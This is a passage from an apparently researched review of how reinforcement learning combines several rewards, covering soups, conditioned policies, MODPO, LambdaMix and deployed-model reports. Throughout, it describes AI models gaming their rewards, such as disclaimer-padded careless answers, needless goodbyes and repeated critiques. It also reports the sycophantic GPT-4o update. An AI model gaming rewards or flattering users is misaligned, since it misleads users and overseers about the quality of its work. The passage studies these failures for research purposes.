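Soups did less well in later comparisons. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) found that training on the weighted sum consistently beat soups for a Llama-2 7B assistant.

Rame and colleagues found a case where training on the sum of the rewards beat the soup. They trained an image generator on two measures of beauty and on the score of a filter for unsafe images. The filter flagged low-quality images less often, so a model could score as safer by producing worse images. They suspect that models trained on strongly opposed rewards end up with weights too far apart to average.

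Easily gamed rewards may cause the same problem. Li and colleagues' auxiliary rewards moved a policy much further from the base policy than the correctness reward did. They measured distance between response distributions, not between parameters, but a copy that has learned to write nine-token guesses still seems a poor candidate for averaging, which requires the copies' parameters to stay close.

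### Rewards that nobody trained on

A soup might still help when the training rewards are wrong, if the errors of different rewards partly cancel. Rame and colleagues tested this on image captions. They trained one model on BLEU1, which measures how many of a caption's words appear in human captions, and another on ROUGE, which measures how much of the human wording a caption covers. They scored the averaged models on metrics that neither model had trained on. The averaged models scored higher than a linear interpolation between the two original models' scores, and the best λ depended on which training metric the new metric resembled.

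They also averaged five models, each trained on a different metric. The averaged model scored better than the starting model on every metric except CIDEr, which the starting model had already been trained to optimise.

This is good evidence that an average is safer than a specialist when the true goal is closely related to the training rewards. But all of these metrics compare the caption with the same human captions, mostly by matching words, so a caption that gets an undeservedly high score on one may well get one on the rest. Rame and colleagues suggest that soups could reduce the effect of badly shaped rewards and help with Goodhart's law, but they didn't test a reward that a model had learned to game. For the language models, their outside checks covered the fluency and general quality of news summaries, so a fluent summary that exploited the reward could still pass.

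### Does averaging dilute an exploit?

Each model in a soup is trained on one reward with nothing to restrain it, so it may learn a strong form of whatever exploit that reward allows. Averaging can weaken the exploit, because the other model never learned it, but it can also make the exploit stronger.

Rame and colleagues show that averaging the parameters of nearby models approximates averaging their predictions. Suppose that the predictions are the logarithms of response probabilities, and that each specialist is the ideal policy for its own reward under the same KL penalty. By the formula in the theory section, the logarithm of a specialist's probability is then the base policy's logarithm plus ri/β, plus a constant. Averaging two of these gives

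log(base probability) + ((1 − λ)·r1 + λ·r2)/β + constant

This is exactly the ideal policy for the weighted sum, so in this idealised case the soup behaves like a policy trained on that sum.

The earlier medical question had four possible responses, including a careless answer with a disclaimer that wrongly raises its harmlessness score. The next table applies the formula at β = 0.02, with harmlessness weighted twice as heavily as helpfulness in the blend. The base policy writes the disclaimer response one time in a thousand.

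| Response | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on harmlessness | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful answer | 100% | 0% | 6% |
| Refusal | 0% | 99% | 11% |
| Careless answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Careless answer with disclaimer | 0% | 1% | 83% |

Neither specialist produces the disclaimer response often. Careful answers earn a higher helpfulness reward, and refusals earn the same harmlessness reward but were a hundred times as common to begin with. The blend favours responses that score reasonably well on both rewards, and the disclaimer response does that best. A developer who inspected the two specialists would find this exploit in at most 1% of either one's responses, but the blend would produce it in 83%.

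This result is calculated rather than measured, and real averages of parameters will match it only roughly, but it shows when averaging should dilute an exploit. Refusals fall from 99% to 11% because the helpfulness specialist has learned to avoid them. Averaging weakens an exploit if another reward clearly penalises it, but an exploit that barely lowers the other rewards can survive or even grow.

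### Target scores in the prompt

Yang and colleagues train a single model without reinforcement learning. They take an existing dataset of prompts and responses, score every response with each reward model, and rescale the scores so that each reward has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They write the scores into the prompt, to one decimal place, and fine-tune the model to reproduce the response. The loss is the usual supervised one, the negative log-probability of the response given the prompt and the scores. Low-scoring responses are also useful for training, because the model learns what responses with particular scores look like.

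Few responses in such a dataset score highly on every reward, so a second stage adds more. Yang and colleagues prompt the model for the maximum score on every reward except one, and for a random score on that one. They score the responses and discard any that fall below a threshold, such as the 70th percentile, on *all* the rewards. The model then trains on the remaining responses and on original data filtered in the same way.

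The user sets weights, and a formula turns them into target scores. With N rewards, any reward with a weight of at least 1/N gets the maximum target. A smaller weight w gets a target that is N·w of the way from the minimum to the maximum. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 set the first reward's target at the maximum and the second's at 40% of the way up its range, while equal weights set both targets at the maximum. A simple proportional rule worked less well.

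On the assistant task, this method produced a better front than soups or training on the weighted sum, as scored by the reward models. It took 153 GPU-hours in total, including two rounds of the second stage, compared with 623 for soups and 1,477 for five policies trained on weighted sums.

Asking this policy for the maximum score amounts to asking it to imitate the highest-scoring responses, including those that the reward model overrates, even though the policy is never trained to maximise a reward directly. The filter keeps a response that excels on one reward however bad it is on the others, so a flat refusal with a top harmlessness score stays in the data. However, the model can learn an exploit only if it appears in the dataset or in the model's own samples, and two rounds offer far fewer chances for that than a long reinforcement learning run. Exploits should therefore be milder, although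 scores from the same reward models can't confirm this. Yang and colleagues warn of a simpler danger, that a malicious user could request harmful scores.

### A direction instead of a target

A target score may be impossible to reach. In *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) give the example of requesting a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. Such a summary may not exist, and a model trained on target scores may then respond unpredictably. They are criticizing an older method, SteerLM, but Yang and colleagues' formula also sets two target scores to their maximums at once whenever the weights are equal.

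In their own method, directional preference alignment, the user supplies a direction, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity to request helpful, short answers. During training, they sample a prompt and a direction, put both into the model's input, and generate several responses. A reward model trained on human and AI ratings scores each response on several qualities. They keep the response with the highest weighted sum of scores, fine-tune the model to make that response more probable, and repeat. Only the ranking matters, so multiplying both weights by ten would not change which response they keep. The optimization pressure depends on how many responses they sample for each prompt and how many rounds they run.

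Like the length penalty in the theory section, the negative weight counteracts a helpfulness model that overrates long answers, but here the user can adjust its strength without retraining. Using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, Wang and colleagues report that they controlled length effectively and that performance was competitive with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

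### Weights inside the parameters

Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, build the weights into the network itself. They use a low-rank adapter, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each large matrix W0 in the model and learns a small correction to it. Their correction is a sum of simple matrices, each multiplied by a strength. Eight strengths are learned numbers that every user shares. The remaining strengths, one per objective, are the user's weights multiplied by a learned scale:

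W = W0 + shared part + s·(λ1·P1 + λ2·P2 + ...)

Here each P is a learned matrix for one objective. At every training step, the method samples random weights λ, inserts them into the network, and measures how well the resulting policy does on each objective. It then combines those measurements using the same weights and updates the adapter. The loss for each objective can come from reinforcement learning, DPO or supervised fine-tuning. After training, the user sets the λs and gets a policy immediately.

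Zhong and colleagues also tried the Tchebycheff rule, which doesn't add the objectives together. It maximises the smallest value of λi·(Ji − zi), where Ji is the policy's performance on objective i and zi is at least as high as any attainable performance. Training therefore focuses on whichever objective has the largest weighted shortfall. If adding were the main fault, this rule should have done better, but it made almost no difference. They compared the rules by hypervolume, the area of the plot that a set of policies covers (larger is better). With DPO, one model scored 0.322 with the weighted sum and 0.317 with the Tchebycheff rule, and another scored 0.337 and 0.334. DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, so this was a mild test of either rule.

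*Panacea* had a larger lead over soups when it was trained with reinforcement learning and graded by reward models than when it was trained with DPO and graded against human labels. With reinforcement learning, its hypervolume was 915 against 517 for soups on one model, and 840 against 519 on another. With DPO, Zhong and colleagues measured how often each policy ranked pairs of responses the way the human labels did. *Panacea*'s hypervolume was then 0.322 against 0.319 for soups in one comparison, and 0.337 against 0.318 in the other. The two scales aren't comparable, and reinforcement learning may produce larger gains than DPO. Still, a large lead on the reward models' scores and a small one on human labels is what we would expect if part of the larger lead were reward-model error.

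The training curves again show the policies learning harmlessness quickly and helpfulness later. When a user asked how cars get stolen, the policy with all its weight on harmlessness declined to answer, because the question might encourage illegal activity. The policy with all its weight on helpfulness explained the methods, then recommended keeping the car secure.

Conditional Language Policy, a similar method also from 2024, samples weights during training, conditions the policy on them, and maximises the rewards under those weights. It injects the weights into the network's attention layers, according to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), which adapts this conditioning so that a model can vary its sensitivity to risk.

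A conditioned policy could learn a different exploit at each setting. In the medical example, the careful answer has the highest measured reward when harmlessness has less than about 43% of the total weight, and the careless answer with a disclaimer has the highest above that. A cautious user who raised the harmlessness weight from 40% to 50% would therefore get less safe answers, with true harmlessness falling from 0.6 towards 0.2. All the settings also share most of their parameters, so a habit learned at one could spread to the others, as brevity spread from easy problems to hard ones in Li and colleagues' gated runs. No study has yet measured either effect directly.

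### Weights inside a preference loss

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) introduces a method called MODPO, which extends DPO to several objectives. The idea follows from the formula for the ideal policy. Write ℓ for the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new and base probabilities. With two rewards, the formula becomes

w1·r1 + w2·r2 = β·ℓ + constant

Suppose that a trained reward model already supplies r2, but only human comparisons are available for r1. Solving for r1 and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula turns the annotators' predicted choice into a statement about the policy. The difference r1(A) − r1(B) becomes

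(β·(ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)) − w2·(r2(A) − r2(B))) / w1

The loss is the negative log-probability of the annotators' choices under this formula. It is the DPO loss with an added margin that depends on the other reward.

For example, suppose both weights are 0.5. Annotators prefer A to B for helpfulness about 73% of the time, which corresponds to a one-point lead, but the harmlessness model scores B two points higher. The weighted difference is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so training favours B despite the annotators' preference. At β = 0.1, it reduces the odds of A over B by a factor of about 150.

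MODPO makes the weights easier to change, but each choice of weights still needs its own training run. In theory, it is equivalent to reinforcement learning on the weighted sum, so its ideal policy is the same and exploits the same errors in the reward. In practice, the policy learns from a fixed set of responses and can't search for new ones that the scorer overrates. But an error in r2 still enters the margin in full for every response in the dataset.

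### Training the ingredients together

The policies averaged in a soup are trained separately. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, keep one adapter per objective but train the adapters together. Their method, LambdaMix, mixes the adapters using the chosen weights, samples a group of eight responses from the mixture, standardises each reward separately as *GDPO* does, and combines the results with the same weights. Training cycles through four settings of the weights, which all start with equal weights and gradually diverge. After training, the user can pick any mixture.

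On helpfulness and harmlessness, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with LambdaMix reached a hypervolume of 0.874. The next-best method, a version of Conditional Language Policy that writes the weights into the prompt, reached 0.776. The two methods differed more in how strongly they responded to the weights. Moving the weights from one extreme to the other changed the average helpfulness score by 1.93 points with LambdaMix and by 0.30 with the other method. At equal weights, LambdaMix also scored higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness than separate policies trained with GRPO and GDPO. It used a fifth as many training responses as the five GRPO policies together, or the five GDPO policies together.

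The method's control depends on using the weights in both the adapter mixture and the reward. When Karouzos and Aletras varied only one of these during training, the range in helpfulness shrank to less than 0.14 points.

The newer methods have no clear ranking. The method in *One Model for All* (2026), which explicitly ties the rewards a policy earns to the weights requested, offered a narrower range than LambdaMix in Karouzos and Aletras's tests. A mixture of experts that trains separate adapters and then learns to route between them beat LambdaMix on one of four models, Olmo 3 7B. Karouzos and Aletras adapted the rival methods to their own training setup, so the results may understate how well those methods can perform.

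Their second task is more informative about Goodhart's law because programs could check both rewards. Models solved grade-school mathematics problems while obeying two instructions, such as using at most 40 words or avoiding commas. For a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, moving the weight from the instructions to correctness raised accuracy from 47.0% to 95.3% and lowered compliance from 97.8% to 74.5%. Every step moved both scores in the expected direction. So a weight can control the trade-off predictably when the checks are sound. It still doesn't protect the hard objective, since accuracy roughly halves when the weight most favors the instructions.

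Even program checks have gaps. One instruction required the whole response to be an object in JSON, a structured data format, but the checker accepted any valid JSON value, including text in quotation marks. A policy could have passed by putting its ordinary answer in quotes, and the published scores would not distinguish this from returning a JSON object.

The third task was to rewrite comments so that they kept their wording but revealed less about the writer. An AI judge, Qwen3-8B, supplied the privacy reward in training and also graded the results. On the larger model, LambdaMix without separate standardisation scored 0.4595 on privacy and the most private GRPO policy scored 0.4505, a difference of one comment in a test of 111. Standardising each reward separately improved the hypervolume on all four models for helpfulness and harmlessness, on two of four for mathematics, and on neither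 of the two for rewriting. It helped most consistently where the scores came from reward models with no natural scale.

### Fronts scored by the rewards used in training

Most of this evidence consists of Pareto fronts, usually plotted with scores from the same reward models that trained the policies. Such a plot can't reveal reward hacking, because hacking raises those scores and makes the front look better.

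In the medical example, suppose a family of policies always gives the response with the highest measured reward, at every setting where both weights are above zero. Without the disclaimer trick, the family consists of the careful answer (0.8 for helpfulness and 0.6 for harmlessness) and the refusal (0.1 and 1.0), and its hypervolume is 0.52. With the trick, the disclaimer response replaces the refusal. Its measured scores are 0.5 and 1.0, so the measured hypervolume rises by about 30%, to 0.68. But its true harmlessness is only 0.2, which puts it inside the area that the careful answer already covers, so the true hypervolume falls to 0.48.

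The averages on a front can also hide odd behaviour at particular settings. Karouzos and Aletras show three LambdaMix responses to a question about manipulative marketing. With all the weight on harmlessness, the policy declined and offered ethical strategies instead. With equal weights, it explained false urgency and warned that fake countdown timers are deceptive. That answer scored 5.7 for helpfulness and 5.8 for harmlessness, lower on both than the answer with no weight on harmlessness, which scored 8.0 and 7.8. One prompt is weak evidence, and the scorer may be at fault rather than the policy.

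Independent grading is scarce and often only partly independent. Rame and colleagues used outside measures to confirm that averaged image models still drew realistic pictures that matched their captions. Zhong and colleagues' human-labelled pairs test how a policy ranks existing responses, not what it writes. *MetaAligner* (2024) used GPT-4 to score each objective separately, but GPT-4 also produced the ratings in UltraFeedback, one of the paper's datasets, so it may miss the same flaws as the training signal. The paper's baseline labelled MODPO is a different algorithm that conditions on target scores, so it provides little evidence about the margin loss. Wang and colleagues point out that judges such as GPT-4 favour long answers, the same bias that their verbosity weight lets a user correct. AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark, has since added an adjustment for length.

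Bai and colleagues' check with a second, held-out reward model is a better test that already exists, and it would also work for a soup or a conditioned policy. The gap between the two reward models' scores at each setting would show where on the front the scores stop being reliable. People would still need to read some of the responses to catch errors that both reward models share. This takes more work for a family of policies than for a single one. A developer who offers eleven settings has to check all eleven policies, because a user can choose the worst of them.

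## Reports from deployed models and practical training

Most of the experiments so far used fairly small models and two or three rewards that researchers chose for study. Developers of commercial chat models combine more signals and usually change several things between releases. When such a model misbehaves, the developer's report is good evidence that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but it rarely isolates the effect of the weights.

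### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday, April 27. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

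The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes an update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the thumbs reward probably amplified the shift.

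The covariance formula from the theory section implies that this could happen without anyone lowering the weight on the primary reward, as long as the thumbs reward pushes towards sycophancy harder than the primary reward pushes against it. If the training algorithm also standardises the sum of the rewards, as GRPO does, adding the thumbs reward reduces the primary reward's effective weight.

OpenAI's account doesn't show which of these happened. It does not identify the primary reward or give any weights, combination formula or training curves. It also doesn't describe a run that kept the other changes but dropped the thumbs reward. User feedback is therefore a plausible cause, but OpenAI has not shown that it was the main one. Memory may have contributed too, since OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases.

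In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how a user feels about an answer at the time, not whether the advice turns out well, so this sounds more like a flawed reward component than a bad balance of weights, though both explanations could be true.

The tests before launch missed the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the evaluation and trial results. Its user trials normally track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups would probably do well on such a test, so the trial was unlikely to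 catch sycophancy.

### A user-feedback reward with published weights

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta ran something close to the experiment missing from OpenAI's account. They trained a reward model to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart, called a Love reaction, on a response. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on this reward, with helpfulness weighted at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three. They randomly assigned real users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

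| Weight on Love | Love reactions, change | Helpfulness score, change | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart (a "Love" reaction) as they finish a pleasant conversation. In the reward model's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The policy learned to say goodbye, and with Love weighted at 0.3 it sometimes did so turn after turn, typically when the user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on Love also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

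Love reactions rose roughly in proportion to the weight, although the smaller gain is uncertain because only about one response in a thousand gets a love reaction. The 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from about 0.7% to 19%. The side effects were not proportional to the weight. Tripling it quadrupled the loss of helpfulness, while most of the increase in goodbyes had already happened at a weight of 0.1.

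Han and colleagues saw no reward hacking at the lower weight and concluded that trying several weights limited the problem effectively. That seems a little generous, given that the rate of goodbyes had nearly tripled. The lower weight made the exploit tolerable, but the reward model still scored goodbyes too highly.

Each reward also had its own set of prompts, so no other reward could directly penalise a needless farewell on the prompts used for Love. Han and colleagues suggest giving the Love reward only when the helpfulness score is high, a form of gating they left for future work. They had noticed that the Love model sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores. Filtering its training data barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate, but the safety score still fell in both versions.

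This is the best evidence from a deployed product that a weight matters, because Han and colleagues changed only the weight. However, they did only one training run at each value.

### Goblins

A reward can also misfire for reasons that have little to do with its weight. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the growing number of goblins and gremlins in its models' metaphors, which began with GPT-5.1. After that model's launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

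The source of ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins was a reward meant to encourage "Nerdy", an optional playful personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. To find the cause, OpenAI compared training outputs with and without creature words for the same task, and checked which rewards scored the ones with creature words higher. The Nerdy reward did so in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

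This audit in effect estimates the sign of the covariance between one reward component and an unwanted property. It needs no new training run, and a developer can repeat it for any property that a program can detect. The same audit, testing for agreement instead of goblins, would have been a natural check on the thumbs reward.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the model's use of creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without them. Reusing the model's own outputs as training examples may then have reinforced the habit. So giving each reward its own prompts, as Han and colleagues did, doesn't confine what the policy learns to those prompts.

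OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding tool.

People noticed the goblins because the word is distinctive. A reward that favoured slightly vaguer answers would be much harder to catch. Public reports can't show how often combined rewards fail in practice, because they omit failures that nobody noticed and developers have little reason to write up a routine combination that worked.

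### How developers have combined safety and helpfulness

Some developers have described at least part of their method. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and switched between their scores instead of adding them. Meta mixed 10% helpfulness data into the safety model's training set, and some safety data into the helpfulness model's. This was sensible because Bai and colleagues had found that a reward model trained on only one objective did worse than chance on the other. Switching means the developer doesn't have to weigh the two scores against each other on any single response, but the developer still has to decide when each score applies.

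For GPT-5, OpenAI multiplies the helpfulness and safety scores, as described earlier, only on safety-related prompts, so the formula doesn't show how OpenAI combines correctness, style and user feedback elsewhere. Even on safety-related prompts, the formula doesn't determine much of the trade-off, because the safety score depends on a written policy for each category of risk. Yuan and colleagues explain that, as part of the same work, OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to judge whether the *response* would materially lower the barrier to harm, rather than whether the *request* sought help with wrongdoing.

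The new policy allows a broad overview of the methods car thieves use, so the same answer can go from a low safety score to a high one with no change to the formula. A developer who published every weight but not the policy would leave out much of what determines the model's behaviour.

### A search agent with five rewards

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. The reward was a weighted sum of five parts. Correctness was measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. A grounding reward favoured answers that drew on the retrieved text. Three penalties discouraged excessive searching, repeated queries and malformed commands.

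Verma places the failure at about step 1,302, when behavioural scores kept climbing while accuracy fell, but the book's table suggests it started earlier. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the share of held-out questions the agent answered exactly right fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, although the training score held at about 0.50 and grounding reached about 88%. By step 1,302 the responses had become too long and the run collapsed. Verma doubled the length limit, but the agent collapsed again at step 1,416, so truncation was not the root cause.

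Verma concluded that the fault lay in the structure of the reward, because the agent could collect the behavioural points without being right. The replacement was

reward = F1 + F1·σ(F1)·(grounding reward − penalties)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and the terms in the last bracket keep their own weights. The multiplier F1·σ(F1) is a smooth gate. It is 0 for an answer with no overlap, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma preferred this to an all-or-nothing gate because a partly correct answer still earns some credit for good behaviour.

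The gate switches off the penalties as well as the grounding reward. A completely wrong answer scores zero however many searches the agent makes, so the agent learns to limit its searches only from answers that are at least partly right. If the penalties exceed the grounding reward by more than about 1.37 points, a perfect answer scores less than a completely wrong one.

Verma reports that the hacking stopped, but doesn't give matched accuracy figures for the old and new rewards. In a later ablation without the gate, the agent did worse but did not collapse, and Verma concludes that gating improves the quality of training more than it prevents collapse. The later runs generally used a separate technique to keep the policy from becoming too predictable, which may be why the ungated sum no longer collapsed. If so, both an exploitable reward and an unstable training run could have contributed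 to the original failure.

The final agent answered 28.2% of questions correctly across six benchmarks, compared with 33.9% for Search-R1, a published 3-billion-parameter search agent. It beat Search-R1 on two of the six. These figures are uncertain because two evaluations of the same version of Verma's agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, averaged 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not resolved the difference. This 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall that first suggested reward hacking.

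The four failed attempts to standardise each reward separately also need qualification. Verma calls the method GDPO, but it differs from Nvidia's GDPO, which also includes that step. One run was unstable and crashed, and another ran out of memory at about step 213. Verma suggests that the rewards were correlated and that equalising them diluted the correctness reward. This explanation is reasonable, but the runs don't test it cleanly.

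In the runs Verma discusses, the number of search turns per question rose sharply about 15 steps before the reward fell, so it may be a useful warning sign. Verma recommends saving a copy of the model and intervening when turns exceed about 1.5 times their usual level, but notes that the threshold comes from these runs alone.

### Critiques that repeated themselves

The main reward for Verma's agent was hard to earn by luck, but a coin flip would earn the main reward in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) half the time. The team, at Alibaba, was training a reward model that compares two responses, writes a critique and then picks the better one. The outcome reward checked only the pick. In the team's tests, even strong models often made the right choice for bad reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 26% of its correct choices.

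They therefore added a process reward for critiques that made the same main points as a human critic. They first measured the share of the human's points that the model covered, and the model learned to write a great many criticisms. They then switched to F1, which also penalizes irrelevant points. In longer training runs, the process reward climbed too high, the outcome reward fell and the responses became excessively long. The model had learned to repeat identical criticisms. The researchers fixed the process reward by telling the scorer to check for repetition first, and did not change the weights. They give no figures for this episode.

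The standard formula already included a gate. A correctly formatted response earned nothing for a wrong choice and 1 + λ·process for a right one. It is unclear whether the gate was active in the run that went wrong, but it would not necessarily have prevented the failure. With λ = 1, suppose the model chooses correctly 80% of the time and earns the process reward on 40% of those choices. Its average reward is 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12. If repetition raises the process reward rate to 70% while accuracy drops to 70%, the average rises to 0.7 × 1.7 = 1.19. A gate removes the reward for wrong answers, but the policy can still increase its total reward by giving fewer right answers with a larger average bonus on each.

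Wang and colleagues also trained a model without the gate. They report an average benchmark score of 0.648 with the gate and 0.628 without it. However, the seven individual scores listed for the gated model average 0.634, so the benefit appears to be about 0.6 percentage points instead of 2. The ungated model did better on two of the seven benchmarks. Leaving out the process reward gave 0.616, so in this case the process reward helped even without a gate.

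### When extra rewards helped

Verma saw something similar with the search agent. When trained on correctness alone, the agent made far too many searches and then collapsed, and Verma stopped the run at about step 600. The run with the full set of gated rewards did not collapse. Verma suggests that using several different rewards preserves some learning signal when one of them stops varying. Penalties on wasteful searching would also have discouraged the excessive searches directly.

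The clearest positive report comes from speech synthesis. In *FlowTTS-GRPO*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), another Alibaba team, trained models to read text aloud in a voice copied from a short recording. They found that optimising a single reward often raised that score but worsened other qualities, so they combined three rewards. One compared the generated voice with the original speaker's, another used speech recognition to check that the words were intelligible, and the third estimated audio quality. This is a practical example of the earlier argument that one component can restrain another.

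The team divided each reward by its standard deviation across the whole training batch before applying the weights. Without this step, audio quality improved faster and voice similarity more slowly, as the theory of spread predicts, because similarity scores varied less. After normalization, the weights behaved much as a designer would expect. When audio quality had a weight of 0.2, it stayed near its starting level. At 1.0, it improved quickly, but similarity improved more slowly. The team chose 0.4, with weights of 1.0 on the other two rewards.

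For one of the models, CosyVoice 3.0, voice similarity on a Chinese test set rose from 0.830 to 0.859 by the measure used in training, and from 0.777 to 0.804 by a measure not used in training. The rate of misrecognised characters rose slightly, from 1.20% to 1.26%. Ten native speakers each of Chinese and English then compared 30 samples from before and after training, and preferred the trained versions in both languages.

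Wang and colleagues take the gain on the second measure as a sign that the model had not exploited the first, but this inference is weaker than it looks. Before this training began, the model already scored higher than real human recordings, which scored 0.775 and 0.755 on the two measures. Above those levels, a higher score may not mean a more faithful voice, and both measures could share the same bias. The listening test is better evidence that the speech improved, but it didn't include a model trained on a single reward, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from combining rewards.
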